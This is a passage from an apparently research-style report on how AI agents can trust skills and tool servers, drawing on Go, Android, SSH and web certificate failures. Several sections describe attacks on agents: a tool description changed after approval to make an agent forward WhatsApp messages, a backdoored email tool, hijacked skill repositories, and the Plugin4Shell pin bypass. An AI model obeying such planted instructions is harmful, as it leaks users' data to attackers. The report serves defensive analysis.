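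Google therefore set up a shared database, which records the hash the first time anyone uses a version through it. Everyone else's tools then check their downloads against that record. This makes it very hard to target one developer, and package authors can check that the recorded hash matches what they wrote. Google also runs a mirror that keeps the first copy of each version and serves it even if the author deletes the original. Google (2023) gives the example of left-pad, a small JavaScript package that was downloaded 2.5 million times in the month before it disappeared from its registry. Its disappearance broke other people's software around the world.

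In November 2021 an attacker used the mirror to distribute a back door in a module named boltdb-go/bolt. The name imitated boltdb/bolt, a database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reports that the attacker waited for the mirror to store the malicious copy, then replaced it with clean code on GitHub. Anyone who then reviewed the code on GitHub saw nothing wrong, but Go's tools kept installing the stored copy for more than three years. Nobody knows how many projects installed it.

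Boychenko describes this as abuse of the mirror's permanent storage. Filippo Valsorda, who helped design the database, disagrees in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*. He argues that the mirror delivered exactly what the author had first published, and that the weak point was GitHub's web page, which displays code without checking it against the database.

Valsorda is right that the check worked, but the mirror helped the attacker. If Go had stored only hashes, later downloads of the clean code would have failed because they didn't match the record, and someone might have asked why. But removing the mirror would bring back the left-pad problem, so Valsorda's remedy of having reviewers read the copy that the tools will install seems better. For a skill, that means reading the folder the agent will load, not the repository its listing links to. This would help only people who reviewed the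 module. The attack began when developers mistook a lookalike name for the real one, and a record of the first copy cannot correct that.

### Checks that don't ask the user

Android uses the same principle for app updates, with much less trouble. When a user installs an app, the phone records which key signed it. If an update isn't signed with the same key, the phone refuses to install it and doesn't ask the user to decide. To install a version signed with a different key, the user has to remove the app first, which usually deletes its data. Since Android 9, developers have been able to change keys by using the old key to approve the new one.

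This makes the developer, who knows whether a change is legitimate, responsible for managing it. Developers also know that a careless change will cut off their users' updates, so false alarms should be rare. The check has the usual gaps, since it accepts a fake app on first installation and a malicious update from anyone who has stolen the key.

Strict enforcement can't be the whole explanation, because HPKP was strict too. App updates and HPKP also differ in what the user has left after a refusal. If a phone rejects an update, the user still has a working app, though perhaps one with an unfixed security flaw. If a browser rejects a website, the visitor can't use the site. A refusal in SSH also blocks access, and Ylonen warns that strict checking can lock people out of reinstalled servers and interrupt a business. An installed skill is more like the app, because an agent that refuses a changed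 version can keep using the old one. A remote tool server is more like the website, because an agent that refuses it loses the tool.

### When trust on first use works

Trust on first use needs a safe first contact, which has been hard to provide automatically. SSH server operators can publish their key fingerprints in the internet's address system, the DNS, so that clients can check a new key without asking anyone. Hennig and colleagues scanned 26.5 million German subdomains and found such records for only 10,462. They could reach an SSH server on 3,267 of those, and half had a fault that made the automatic check unsafe, such as a fingerprint that didn't match the server's key. The researchers notified 518 domain owners, and 27% fixed the problem. For components, a link from the publisher's own website is probably a safer first contact than a registry search, where lookalikes can appear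 beside the genuine component.

Changes also need to be rare enough for a warning to be informative. Ylonen finds that trust on first use works well in small, stable settings with technically skilled users but offers little security in large ones where servers are frequently added and removed. Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* suggests turning the check off for test machines that people constantly reinstall. The frequency of warnings also depends on what the software remembers. A publisher's key can stay the same across many releases, but skills have no standard place for a signature, so an agent usually has only a skill's hash to remember. That hash changes with every update, whether or not the update is malicious.

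An agent may not get tired of warnings as people do, but it also lacks the information needed to judge a change. An agent with a command line could delete a saved key as easily as the students did, and the warning alone would give it no better reason to do so. It needs evidence from outside the connection, such as an approval signed with the old key or an announcement on a site it can verify separately. If it finds none, it should keep the old version or stop.

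## What can change after an agent has approved a skill or tool?

After approving a component, an agent can detect changes only in what it recorded at the time. It might have recorded a name (such as the repository a skill came from), the publisher's account or key, or a hash of the exact files. Programmers call recording any of these "pinning", although they protect against different things. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, gives an example of pinning a plugin marketplace to a branch called "main". A branch is a movable label in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. The repository's owner can move the label to new code at any time, so a user who follows the example has pinned only a name.

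| What the agent recorded | What it notices | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A name or web address | The name stops working | A new owner, and any new content |
| The publisher's account or key | A release by someone else | A bad release by the publisher, or by a thief using the account or key |
| A hash of the content | Any change to the files | Changes to whatever the files fetch when they run |

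### How much risk updates add

Checking a skill's hash catches the most changes, but it also keeps out security fixes. Suppose a skill has a 1% chance of being malicious when the agent installs it, and each update has a 0.1% chance of turning a good skill malicious. An agent that trusts the publisher through 50 updates has a 1 − 0.99 × 0.999^50, or about 5.8%, chance of receiving a malicious version, while an agent that keeps the first version stays at 1%. With ten such skills, the chance of receiving at least one malicious version is about 45% for the agent that updates and 10% for the one that doesn't, if the skills are independent.

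These figures leave out honest mistakes. An agent that never updates keeps every flaw it installed, and Snyk's scan suggests that serious flaws are common. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of exploiting an unfixed flaw in each period between updates, the frozen skill's risk also reaches 5.8%. If the chance per period is higher than 0.1%, refusing updates is riskier than accepting them. Neither rate is well known for skills, and both surely vary. A skill that only gives instructions for formatting documents has few flaws to fix, whereas a tool server that accepts files from strangers may need fixes quickly.

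An agent can partly avoid this trade-off by waiting to install updates. If other users and scanners catch 80% of malicious updates within a week, an agent that installs every update a week late faces a risk of 0.02% per update, and its total risk over 50 updates falls to about 2%. However, it also gets each fix a week late. If every agent waited, only the scanners would be left to find malicious updates.

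Recording a hash also makes it more worthwhile for a user to inspect a version carefully, because the review stays valid for as long as the agent runs exactly that version.

### Names that change hands

A pinned name helps only while it belongs to the same person. When a user renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old addresses to the new ones, but anyone can then register the old account name and may be able to publish different files at the old addresses. GitHub prevents this for heavily downloaded repositories by permanently retiring their names, but repositories below the download threshold don't get this protection.

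The seven abandoned repositories that Holzbauer and colleagues found were open to this kind of takeover, called repository hijacking. Of the 121 listed skills that pointed to them, 77 were on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. Both registries only link to GitHub, so after a takeover, users would have received the new owner's files under the old listing.

To confirm that GitHub would allow a takeover, the researchers registered the old account names and entered the repository names, but did not create the repositories. They kept the accounts so nobody else could use them. Because they had to register each account by hand, they checked only repositories with at least five stars, so seven is a minimum. Few people seem to have used the affected skills. The median one had 25 downloads on skills.sh, and the most popular had 2,032.

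AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, calls the same kind of takeover SkillJacking. Its *Plugin4Shell* gives a much larger count of 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents. The number of skills is plausible because it is less than eight times the earlier count, and listings on skills.sh grew more than 17-fold between March and September. The number of agents is harder to judge because it averages about 145 per skill, far above the median of 25 downloads, though a few very popular skills could account for that.

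An agent or registry could catch many takeovers by recording who owned the name. On GitHub, it could record the account's permanent number, which does not pass to the next person who registers the account name. Skill names are a less reliable guide to origin than repository names. Of the 1.43 million skills analyzed in *Skills Are Not Islands*, 58.7% shared a name with at least one other skill. Attackers have also reused the names of abandoned models.

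In November Anthropic (2026) tied some names to their sources in Claude Code, its coding agent. If an organization's administrators have declared where a plugin marketplace comes from, employees can no longer add a marketplace from elsewhere under the same name. This stops an impostor from using the name, but it would not stop someone who took over the declared source.

### Publishers that turn malicious

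A publisher can also change what it ships without the account changing hands. The tool server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. An independent developer published it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and the first 15 versions worked as described. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that version 1.0.16 contained a new line of code that secretly copied an outside address on every email the agent sent. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

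Checking the publisher's account would not have caught this, because the same account had published every version. The 15 good releases were also weaker evidence than they seem, because a publisher who put malicious code in one release in 20 would still have a 46% chance of producing 15 clean ones in a row. An agent that had recorded the hash of an earlier version would have been safe until someone approved the update, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would have had very little to read. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers have used the same sequence with skills, cloning existing ones and later adding code that steals credentials.

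A remote tool server may change a tool without releasing a new version to compare with the approved one. The server sends the agent a description of each tool, and the agent puts these descriptions in the model's context. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a server that offered a harmless trivia tool until the user had approved it. The server then sent a new description with instructions that led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker. The agent sent them through a separate WhatsApp tool server, which the user also trusted and nobody had altered.

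The user in that demonstration had in effect approved a server's address. In its advice on securing Claude Code plugins, Red Hat (2026) warns that a plugin that fixes a server's address doesn't prevent the server's behavior from changing. An agent can record a hash of the tool descriptions and ask the user to approve them again if they change. It can't do this for the program on the operator's machine, or for the tool's results, which normally differ from one call to the next.

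### Plugin4Shell and pins that nobody checked

Pinning a skill or tool to an approved version should prevent anyone from swapping its files unnoticed. Git identifies each commit, or saved state of a repository, by a 40-character hash. A plugin marketplace can list a plugin with the hash of the commit its reviewers approved, and every agent should then install exactly that code. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent describes a plugin pinned this way as immune to later branch changes.

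On September 17, 2026, AIR reported that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI asked Git for the approved commit but never checked what they received. Their developers had assumed that a request for a hash could only return the commit with that hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git also allows a branch name that looks like a hash, and uses the branch if both exist. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while it reported that the pin was intact. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result.

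The fix is one line of code that checks the commit the agent has after fetching a plugin against the pinned one, and stops if they differ. Go's tools already made a similar check by hashing downloaded files, so they would have rejected swapped code.

The flaw also put already-installed plugins at risk. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. So a user could receive the attacker's code without clicking on anything.

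AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, and its report overstates the discovery. AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", although Holzbauer and colleagues had described repository hijacking in May. The attacker first had to control a plugin's repository, yet AIR presents everyone who installs marketplace plugins with one of the four agents as exposed. AIR also acknowledges that GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, which implies that in three of the four agents the attack worked only on plugins hosted elsewhere. Gemini CLI, the fourth, did not have that protection. AIR's count of "millions of agents" is therefore a better estimate of how many had the flaw than of how many an attacker could have reached.

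There is good evidence for the flaw itself, because OpenAI publicly listed a matching fix. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages in late September.

| Agent | Fix | What the maker's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, June 16 | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on August 12 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
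| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about checking the installed commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to another tool |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, the standard identifier that organizations use to track which software needs fixing. Anthropic's release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179*, list nine changes, and the only one about plugins concerns how fast they load. The public evidence for Anthropic's fix is therefore AIR's statement that Anthropic confirmed it on June 17. A company that pinned every plugin and used release notes to decide when to update would not have learned from them that its pins could fail.

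### What a skill fetches when it runs

As Pandey and colleagues' sample showed, a skill can bring in new code even if its own files never change, because skill authors rarely specify an exact version of every piece of software the skill relies on.

*Skills Are Not Islands* shows how long the chains of such dependencies can get. The skill format has no standard way to list dependencies, so the researchers built a tool that looks for them in a skill's text and scripts. About 22% of skills relied on outside services, 15% on software packages and 9% on other skills. A skill that uses another skill also takes on everything the other one needs. About 72% of the packages from npm and 73% of those from PyPI, its Python counterpart, came in through another skill and were not declared by the first. For tool servers with possible security flaws, 93% of the dependencies were indirect. A reviewer who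 read only the first skill would not have seen any of these indirect dependencies.

The shares for indirect dependencies may be off, because the tool could not always identify which skill an author meant. If no skill matched a name exactly, the tool accepted the highest-scoring near match above a threshold, and most skill names are not unique. On a set of hand-labeled skills, it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented dependencies. The broad finding that reviewers don't see most of the packages would still hold if a fair number of the matches were wrong.

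Skills are even harder to trace when people reuse them by copying the folder into their own project, as they often do, because the copy may not record the original repository or version. Fixes to the original then never reach the copy, and removing a malicious original leaves its copies in place. The researchers found copies of a known malicious skill, clawhub1, in another project's repository and reported them to the developers.

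A web address in the instructions is an even looser dependency, since the page's owner can change it at any time. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security company got a harmless-looking skill past every check and then replaced the page it linked to. The reviewers had read the right files, but the agent later followed a version of the page that did not exist at the time of the review.

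Honest authors can create the same opening by accident. Software documentation often uses a made-up web address to show where users should put their own. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub that cited placeholder domains that were sending some visitors to scams. The authors presumably thought the addresses led nowhere. The figures count citations, so they don't show that any agent opened one of the pages, and a scam aimed at people might not affect an agent. But whoever controls such a domain could replace the scam with instructions for agents without changing the skills. Authors can avoid the problem by using example.com, which internet standards reserve for this purpose.

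Scanners can flag such addresses. On skills.sh, one scanner reported a medium-risk "unverifiable external dependency" because a web address could control the agent while it runs. The flagged text was a guide to installing plugins, which has to mention where plugins come from. More than a fifth of skills rely on outside services, so agents would probably see this warning too often to stop each time.

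### Repairs and what they leave open

Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that registries store permanent copies of skills, as ClawHub does, instead of linking to repositories. Someone who takes over the original repository then can't change the stored version, so everyone who installs that version gets the files that reviewers saw. But a permanent copy also preserves accidental flaws and any malicious code that was there from the start, as the Go mirror preserved a back door. If the registry later removes a bad version, the copies on users' machines keep running, so agents would also need to check regularly for withdrawn versions.

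The proposal to retire abandoned names deals with hijacking more directly. GitHub already retires the names of popular repositories and could do the same for any repository that a skill registry lists. This would do little harm, since few honest newcomers need a stranger's old name. It would not help when an owner sells an account or a thief steals one, because the name never becomes vacant. It also would not cover web domains, which anyone can buy once the owner stops paying for them.

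Asking the user for consent again after every change would protect against bad releases by a known publisher if users read what they approved. In the earlier example, ten skills with 50 updates each would produce 500 requests, and on average only one request in 1,000 would be for a malicious update. Users would soon approve them all, as they do with SSH warnings. An agent could ask only when an update needs new permissions, so that its requests were rarer and more informative. But this would not have caught the postmark-mcp update, because a tool that sends email needs no new permission to send one more copy. For components that handle private data, it seems better to have a person or another model read the differences between versions before the agent accepts an update.

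*Skills Are Not Islands* recommends that skill authors keep something like a lockfile, a record of the exact version and source of everything a skill uses, as package managers have long done. This would prevent a software library from changing unnoticed, provided that the agent enforced the record and checked what it had installed. Someone would have to update the record whenever a library needed a security fix, and many skills have no active maintainer to do it. A lockfile also can't prevent a remote service from changing. An agent that uses such a service can only limit what it sends there and what it does in response to the answers.

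## How do central authorities vouch for others, and how have they failed?

A program doesn't have to take a new publisher's key on faith if someone it already trusts vouches for the key. On the web, certificate authorities do this by signing certificates for web addresses. An agent relies on them whenever it downloads a skill or calls a remote tool server over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol. App and browser-extension stores do something similar for software. Both kinds of authority have failed repeatedly, but the web's system has recovered better, mainly because browser makers can stop trusting an authority.

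### How software checks a certificate

Suppose an agent downloads a skill from example.com. The server sends a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The agent's software should then go through these steps:

1. It starts from a list of root certificates, which contain the public keys of the authorities it accepts. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain such a list, and much other software copies one of theirs.
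2. It follows the chain of signatures. A root usually vouches for an intermediate certificate, which in turn vouches for the site's certificate. Every signature must be valid, and the chain must end at a root on the list.
3. It checks that the site's certificate names example.com.
4. It checks that the certificates have not expired.
5. It checks that the authority has not revoked (canceled) any of them.

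Revocation, the last step, has long been the weakest. Zeltser (2026), in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, notes that browsers by default connected anyway when they could not complete a revocation check. An attacker who can intercept a connection can often block the check too. Google and Mozilla now send lists of revoked certificates to their browsers, but plenty of other software does not check for revocation.

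A certificate that passes every check shows that the agent has reached whoever controls example.com, but not what that person intends. According to Princeton CITP's *Web Security Trust Models*, certificates were originally meant to guarantee which real person or company was behind a site, but market pressure led authorities to cut corners. For many certificates, authorities now check only that the applicant controls the domain, an automatic process that takes less than a minute. A thief who registers a lookalike of example.com can get a certificate as valid as the real site's.

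Authorities also sell certificates for which they check a company's legal identity. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and got one of these certificates in its name. The well-known payments company Stripe is a different firm, registered in Delaware. The authority made no mistake, because two American companies can have the same name if they register in different states.

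### One weak authority is enough

A root certificate normally lets its owner vouch for any site in the world. The owner of example.com may choose a careful authority, but a careless one can still sign a certificate for example.com, and visitors' software will accept it. Browsers have no practical way to trust one authority a little less than another.

Suppose that a browser accepts 150 authorities, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of falling to an attacker. (These numbers are illustrative.) The chance that at least one falls in a given year is

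1 − 0.999^150 ≈ 14%.

Over ten years, the site's risk is about 78%. If visitors' software accepted only the authority that the site's owner had chosen, the yearly risk would be 0.1%.

Site owners can publish a DNS record that names the authorities they use. Since 2017, other authorities have had to check for this record and refuse to issue a certificate for the site. This stops an honest authority from issuing one by mistake, but an intruder who controls an authority's signing system can ignore the record.

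Some authorities are surely riskier than others, and this affects the remedy. If ten careless authorities each had a 1.4% chance of being compromised and the other 140 each had a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one compromise would still be about 14%, but removing those ten would cut it to 1.4%. Browser makers therefore have good reason to look for signs of carelessness and act on them before an attack.

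### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and made more than 500 false certificates. One covered every address under google.com, and the attackers used it to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19, nine days after the intruders made the Google certificate. It revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and told nobody outside the company about the break-in.

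The Google certificate came to light in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning. Google had built the keys of its own sites into Chrome, a form of pinning, so Chrome detected the wrong key. Other browsers accepted the certificate. The security company Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, whose users had probably received the false certificate. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, the first time they had removed an authority entirely, and the company went bankrupt in September.

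In *Empirical Analysis of Public Key Infrastructures and Investigation of Improvements*, Holz (2014) surveyed this and other incidents and concluded that some had brought the web's certificate system close to failure. Holz also found that nobody had properly addressed the criticisms experts had made of the system from early on.

Symantec was a far larger authority, and it failed mostly through bad management. In 2015 it admitted to signing 23 test certificates, covering five organizations including Google, without the domain owners' knowledge. Google (2015) then found several more in public records with "a few minutes of work". Another audit by Symantec turned up 164 more certificates, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. In 2017 Google concluded that Symantec had also let four outside companies issue certificates without proper supervision. Google thought at least 30,000 certificates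 were in doubt, while Symantec put the number at 127. Google and Mozilla withdrew their trust in stages, and Symantec sold the business to its competitor DigiCert.

Entrust lost browsers' trust without any known break-in. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates, and Mozilla followed. Both cited several years of failures to follow the rules. In one case that spring, Entrust had issued thousands of certificates that lacked a required field, and it was slow to revoke them because replacing them would inconvenience its customers. Although the missing field endangered nobody, an authority that bends a rule to spare its customers may do so again when the fault is dangerous. By the arithmetic above, it is better to act early.

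In 2025 Chrome also stopped accepting new certificates from two smaller authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* reports that the change applied to certificates issued after July 31 and that Google cited patterns of concerning behavior over the previous year.

### Logs expose bad certificates but don't prevent them

DigiNotar could keep quiet because outsiders could not see which certificates an authority had signed. In 2012, Google proposed a remedy called Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public, searchable logs whose entries cannot be deleted. The log returns a signed receipt, and the major browsers now reject certificates without one. Chrome has fully enforced this since 2018.

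An attacker can still obtain a false certificate, but to use it against a browser, they have to publish it in a log where the site's real owner can find it. The system no longer depends on every authority getting everything right, as long as someone reads the logs.

In September 2026, attackers broke into the organizations that run the internet domain endings for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, which gave them control of every domain with those endings. They used it to pass the certificate authorities' automatic domain check and obtain certificates for several Google sites. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) found no reason to blame the authorities, which had checked that the applicants controlled the domains, as they did. An authority can therefore follow its procedure and still approve an attacker who has gained control of what it checks.

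The logs limited the damage. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, revoked the ones for Google and YouTube domains four to six days after issuing them, going by the dates in Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*. Google also searched the logs for other victims and blocked the certificates it found. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports a separate search that found 32 unauthorized certificates in total.

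Cloudflare, a company that runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, did much worse with the same tool. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up web addresses. Fina said they were for internal testing. An outsider noticed them in September 2025, about 18 months after the first one. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them but admitted it should have caught them earlier. In a public discussion of the case, *Incident Report* (2025), Andrew Ayer pointed to another suspect certificate, for one of Oracle's addresses.

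If Cloudflare can miss twelve false certificates for one of its best-known addresses, the developer of a small tool server will probably miss one too. Short certificate lifetimes are the better protection for sites that nobody watches. Zeltser reports that the maximum lifetime fell from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026, and it is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. A single false certificate will then expire within seven weeks even if nobody finds it.

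### eMudhra and the software that isn't a browser

The most serious recent failure involved eMudhra, an Indian authority. In April 2025 its staff created keys for eight intermediate certificates, and a fault in the procedure made the keys so weak that anyone could work them out from the public certificates. An attacker with any one of the six keys meant for websites could have impersonated any site. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that two independent audits missed the fault, which went undetected for 18 months.

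Browser makers acted quickly once someone noticed the compromise. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on October 17, 2026 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20.

Removing eMudhra from the root lists would not have been enough, because a larger authority, Sectigo, had also signed the eight intermediates. Software that rejected eMudhra's root could still have followed a chain to Sectigo's. *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* (Jxck, 2026) explains that dropping Sectigo's root as well would have cut off unrelated sites that depend on it. Google used a more precise fix, described in its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). It blocked the eight intermediates' keys,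 which covered every certificate that used them, whoever had signed it.

People using up-to-date browsers were probably never in danger. No website certificate signed with these keys had appeared in the logs, so browsers that require a log receipt would have rejected a forgery. But in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) points out that most other software checks neither logs nor revocation by default. His examples include the download tool curl, the programming languages Python and Go, Git, and package managers.

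Agents use these programs to fetch components. For 18 months, an attacker on the network path could have impersonated any site and sent agents altered files, unless the agents also checked a signature or a hash from another source. A browser user and an agent visiting the same HTTPS address therefore don't get the same protection.

This software also took longer to repair, because many programs carry their own copy of a root list. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) lists separate updates for Go, Node.js, several versions of Linux and Python's package installer, among others. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organizations don't know where all their copies are. The weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so the short lifetimes that now protect website certificates would not have helped.

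eMudhra's chairman said there had been no compromises or data breaches, and India's IT ministry accused some social media accounts of fearmongering. No evidence of an attack has appeared. That is reassuring for browsers, where a forgery would have left a public record. It is much less reassuring for everything else, where it would not have.

### Authorities that vouch for software

Two of eMudhra's weak keys were for code signing. A software company signs its programs with a certified key, and the operating system shows users the company's name or leaves out a warning it would otherwise show. Attackers have got around this check by deceiving authorities and by stealing keys from companies that an authority had correctly identified.

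In January 2001 VeriSign, then the leading certificate authority, issued two code-signing certificates to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread with drivers signed with a key stolen from the chipmaker Realtek. Both kinds of abuse continue. In October 2025 Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates that a ransomware group had used to sign files such as fake installers for Teams. In a 2018 study of Windows code signing, Doowon Kim and colleagues found that authorities took an average of 171 days to revoke a certificate after malware signed with it appeared.

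One reason for the delay is that, as Zeltser notes, code signing has no general equivalent of the web's logs, so a company whose key has been stolen can't look up what the thief has signed. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, does keep a public log and uses certificates that last only minutes, but its adoption is uneven.

App stores inspect programs as well as identifying their developers, but this did not stop XcodeGhost in 2015, a real-world attack similar to Thompson's compiler attack. Developers use Xcode to build iPhone apps. Because downloads from Apple were slow in China, some developers got Xcode from file-sharing sites, where someone had altered the copies to add hidden code to every app built with them. The developers submitted these apps under their own names, and Apple approved them, including a version of the messaging app WeChat. The hidden code sent details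 about each device to the attacker's server, and Apple said it had no evidence of anything worse.

Verifying the developers' identities, as Google is starting to do on Android, would not have helped, because they were who they said they were and meant no harm. Apple had assumed that honest developers use tools that have not been tampered with. A build attestation recording which copy of Xcode built each app might have exposed the problem.

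Updates have been the weak point for browser extensions. Google's Chrome Web Store gives a "Featured" badge to extensions that its staff have reviewed by hand, and another badge to publishers with a verified identity and a good record. In July 2025 Koi Security reported 18 malicious extensions for Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, with 2.3 million users in total. Several had a badge or featured placement. Some had been harmless for years until an update made them malicious, and the badge users saw did not change after the update.

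Urban VPN Proxy, which also had a Featured badge, began collecting its users' conversations with AI chatbots in an update that July. Koi Security exposed the collection in December. The publisher mentioned it in the privacy policy, so a reviewer who compared the code with the policy might have approved the update.

| Case | Who had vouched | Reach | Time until someone acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Microsoft certificates, 2001 | VeriSign | No known victims | About 7 weeks, to a public warning |
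| Stuxnet's Realtek-signed drivers, 2010 | VeriSign | About 100,000 computers | Nearly 6 months, to revocation |
| XcodeGhost, 2015 | Apple's App Store | 128 million users | Up to 6 months, to removal |
| Cyberhaven's extension, 2024 | Chrome Web Store | About 400,000 users | About a day, to removal |
| Urban VPN Proxy, 2025 | Chrome Web Store, with a badge | About 6 million Chrome users | About 5 months, to exposure |

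The Cyberhaven case was so short because the publisher, which sells security software, spotted the false update and replaced it. Attackers had tricked an employee into giving them access to the company's store account. In the Urban VPN case, the publisher had shipped the update itself, so users had to wait for an outsider to examine it.

### Who pays, and who can be removed

Most certificate authorities earn their money from the sites they vouch for. Those customers want certificates quickly, cheaply and without interruptions. A false certificate harms visitors or the owners of other sites, and neither group pays the authority. Authorities also choose and pay their own auditors, which may partly explain why two audits missed eMudhra's keys.

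The conflict is clearest in revocation, because an authority that revokes certificates on time annoys the customers affected, while one that quietly delays will usually get away with it. In July 2026 the Greek authority HARICA found that it had issued certificates in breach of its own policy, and industry rules gave it five days to revoke them. CESNET, the Czech academic network, published a notice titled *Information on HARICA Incidents* that asked administrators to renew the affected certificates as soon as possible. Some had to do it twice because the replacements were faulty too.

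Authorities can fail for reasons other than payment. Let's Encrypt charges its users nothing, which removes the conflict over money, but it checks only control of a domain and so could not have stopped the country-domain hijackers. An authority that charges can also have too little at stake for the threat of removal to discipline it. Certificates brought in only 1% of eMudhra's revenue, and five days after the report it announced that it would leave the business, complaining of the cost of compliance.

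Some authorities are too big to remove quickly. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days, but Chrome did not end its trust in Symantec until October 2018, three years after Google's findings in October 2015. Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, so rejecting them at once would have broken much of the web. Removing even a small authority can cut users off from websites. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public file on one such removal, links to complaints that Firefox could no longer open two Indian government sites.

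Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* quotes a policy that an authority's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it. This is sensible, but an authority with more customers is more valuable to users, so it can be more careless before the risk outweighs its value. Chrome's usual compromise is to keep accepting an authority's existing certificates but reject new ones, as it did with Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. This way, nothing breaks immediately and customers have time to switch to another authority.

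App stores have no equivalent of the browser makers that oversee certificate authorities. Apple approves apps, takes a commission on many of their sales, and alone decides whether its review was good enough. A user who loses confidence in that review can't switch to another reviewer without leaving the App Store, which for most iPhone owners means buying a different phone. Google is in a similar position with Chrome extensions, and so is ClawHub with skills.

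Skills have one advantage here, because the same skill can run on dozens of competing agents. The companies that make those agents could treat registries the way browser makers treat certificate authorities. They could publish conditions, watch for failures, and stop accepting new components from a registry that keeps approving bad ones. For this to work, registries would have to keep a public log of everything they approve, and agents would have to check for withdrawn approvals each time they load a component. Otherwise agents would keep accepting components whose approval had been withdrawn, just as curl in October 2026 still accepted certificates that Firefox had blocked within three hours.

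## How well do registries of agent skills and tool servers vet what they list?

A registry can check who is publishing a component and what the component contains. The rules about publishers have become fairly strict. Checking contents is harder, and the best evidence on how well it works comes from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, where attackers uploaded a lot of malware in early 2026.

### Who may publish under a name

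Almost anyone can publish on ClawHub. At the time of the attacks, a publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old. That minimum may have risen since, because a user-written guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that puts it at 14 days. A waiting period slows down an attacker who has just lost an account, but not one who registered several in advance.

ClawHub is stricter about names. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a plugin's name can begin with its owner's name, as in @openclaw/dronzer, and only people with access to the @openclaw account can publish it. A company that finds its name taken can file a claim with public proof, and ClawHub's staff will review the claim. Authors also can't label their skills with any of 16 reserved topics, such as "official", "verified" and "trusted".

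The official MCP Registry, which is still a preview, ties each tool server's name to its publisher's verified identity. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes two main ways to verify that identity. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" gets names that start with io.github.alice. To get a name based on a web domain, a publisher creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs with the private key. Only a GitHub organization's owners can now publish under its name, so ordinary members can no longer overwrite its tool servers.

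None of this involves looking at the tool server itself. According to the documentation on what access a publisher's GitHub token needs, the registry "never reads or writes your code".

Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes a newer proposal, an open standard for finding tools, skills and other agents across the web. Under Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), each publisher puts a catalog file on its own website, and search services index these catalogs much as search engines index web pages. Every entry's identifier contains the publisher's domain, so no central body has to grant names, as API Evangelist notes. After finding an entry, an agent connects to the publisher directly.

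| Route | What the publisher must control | Example of a name | What defeats the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub plugin | The owner's ClawHub account | @openclaw/dronzer | A stolen account or access token |
| MCP Registry, GitHub login | A GitHub account, or ownership of an organization | io.github.alice/weather-server | A stolen GitHub account |
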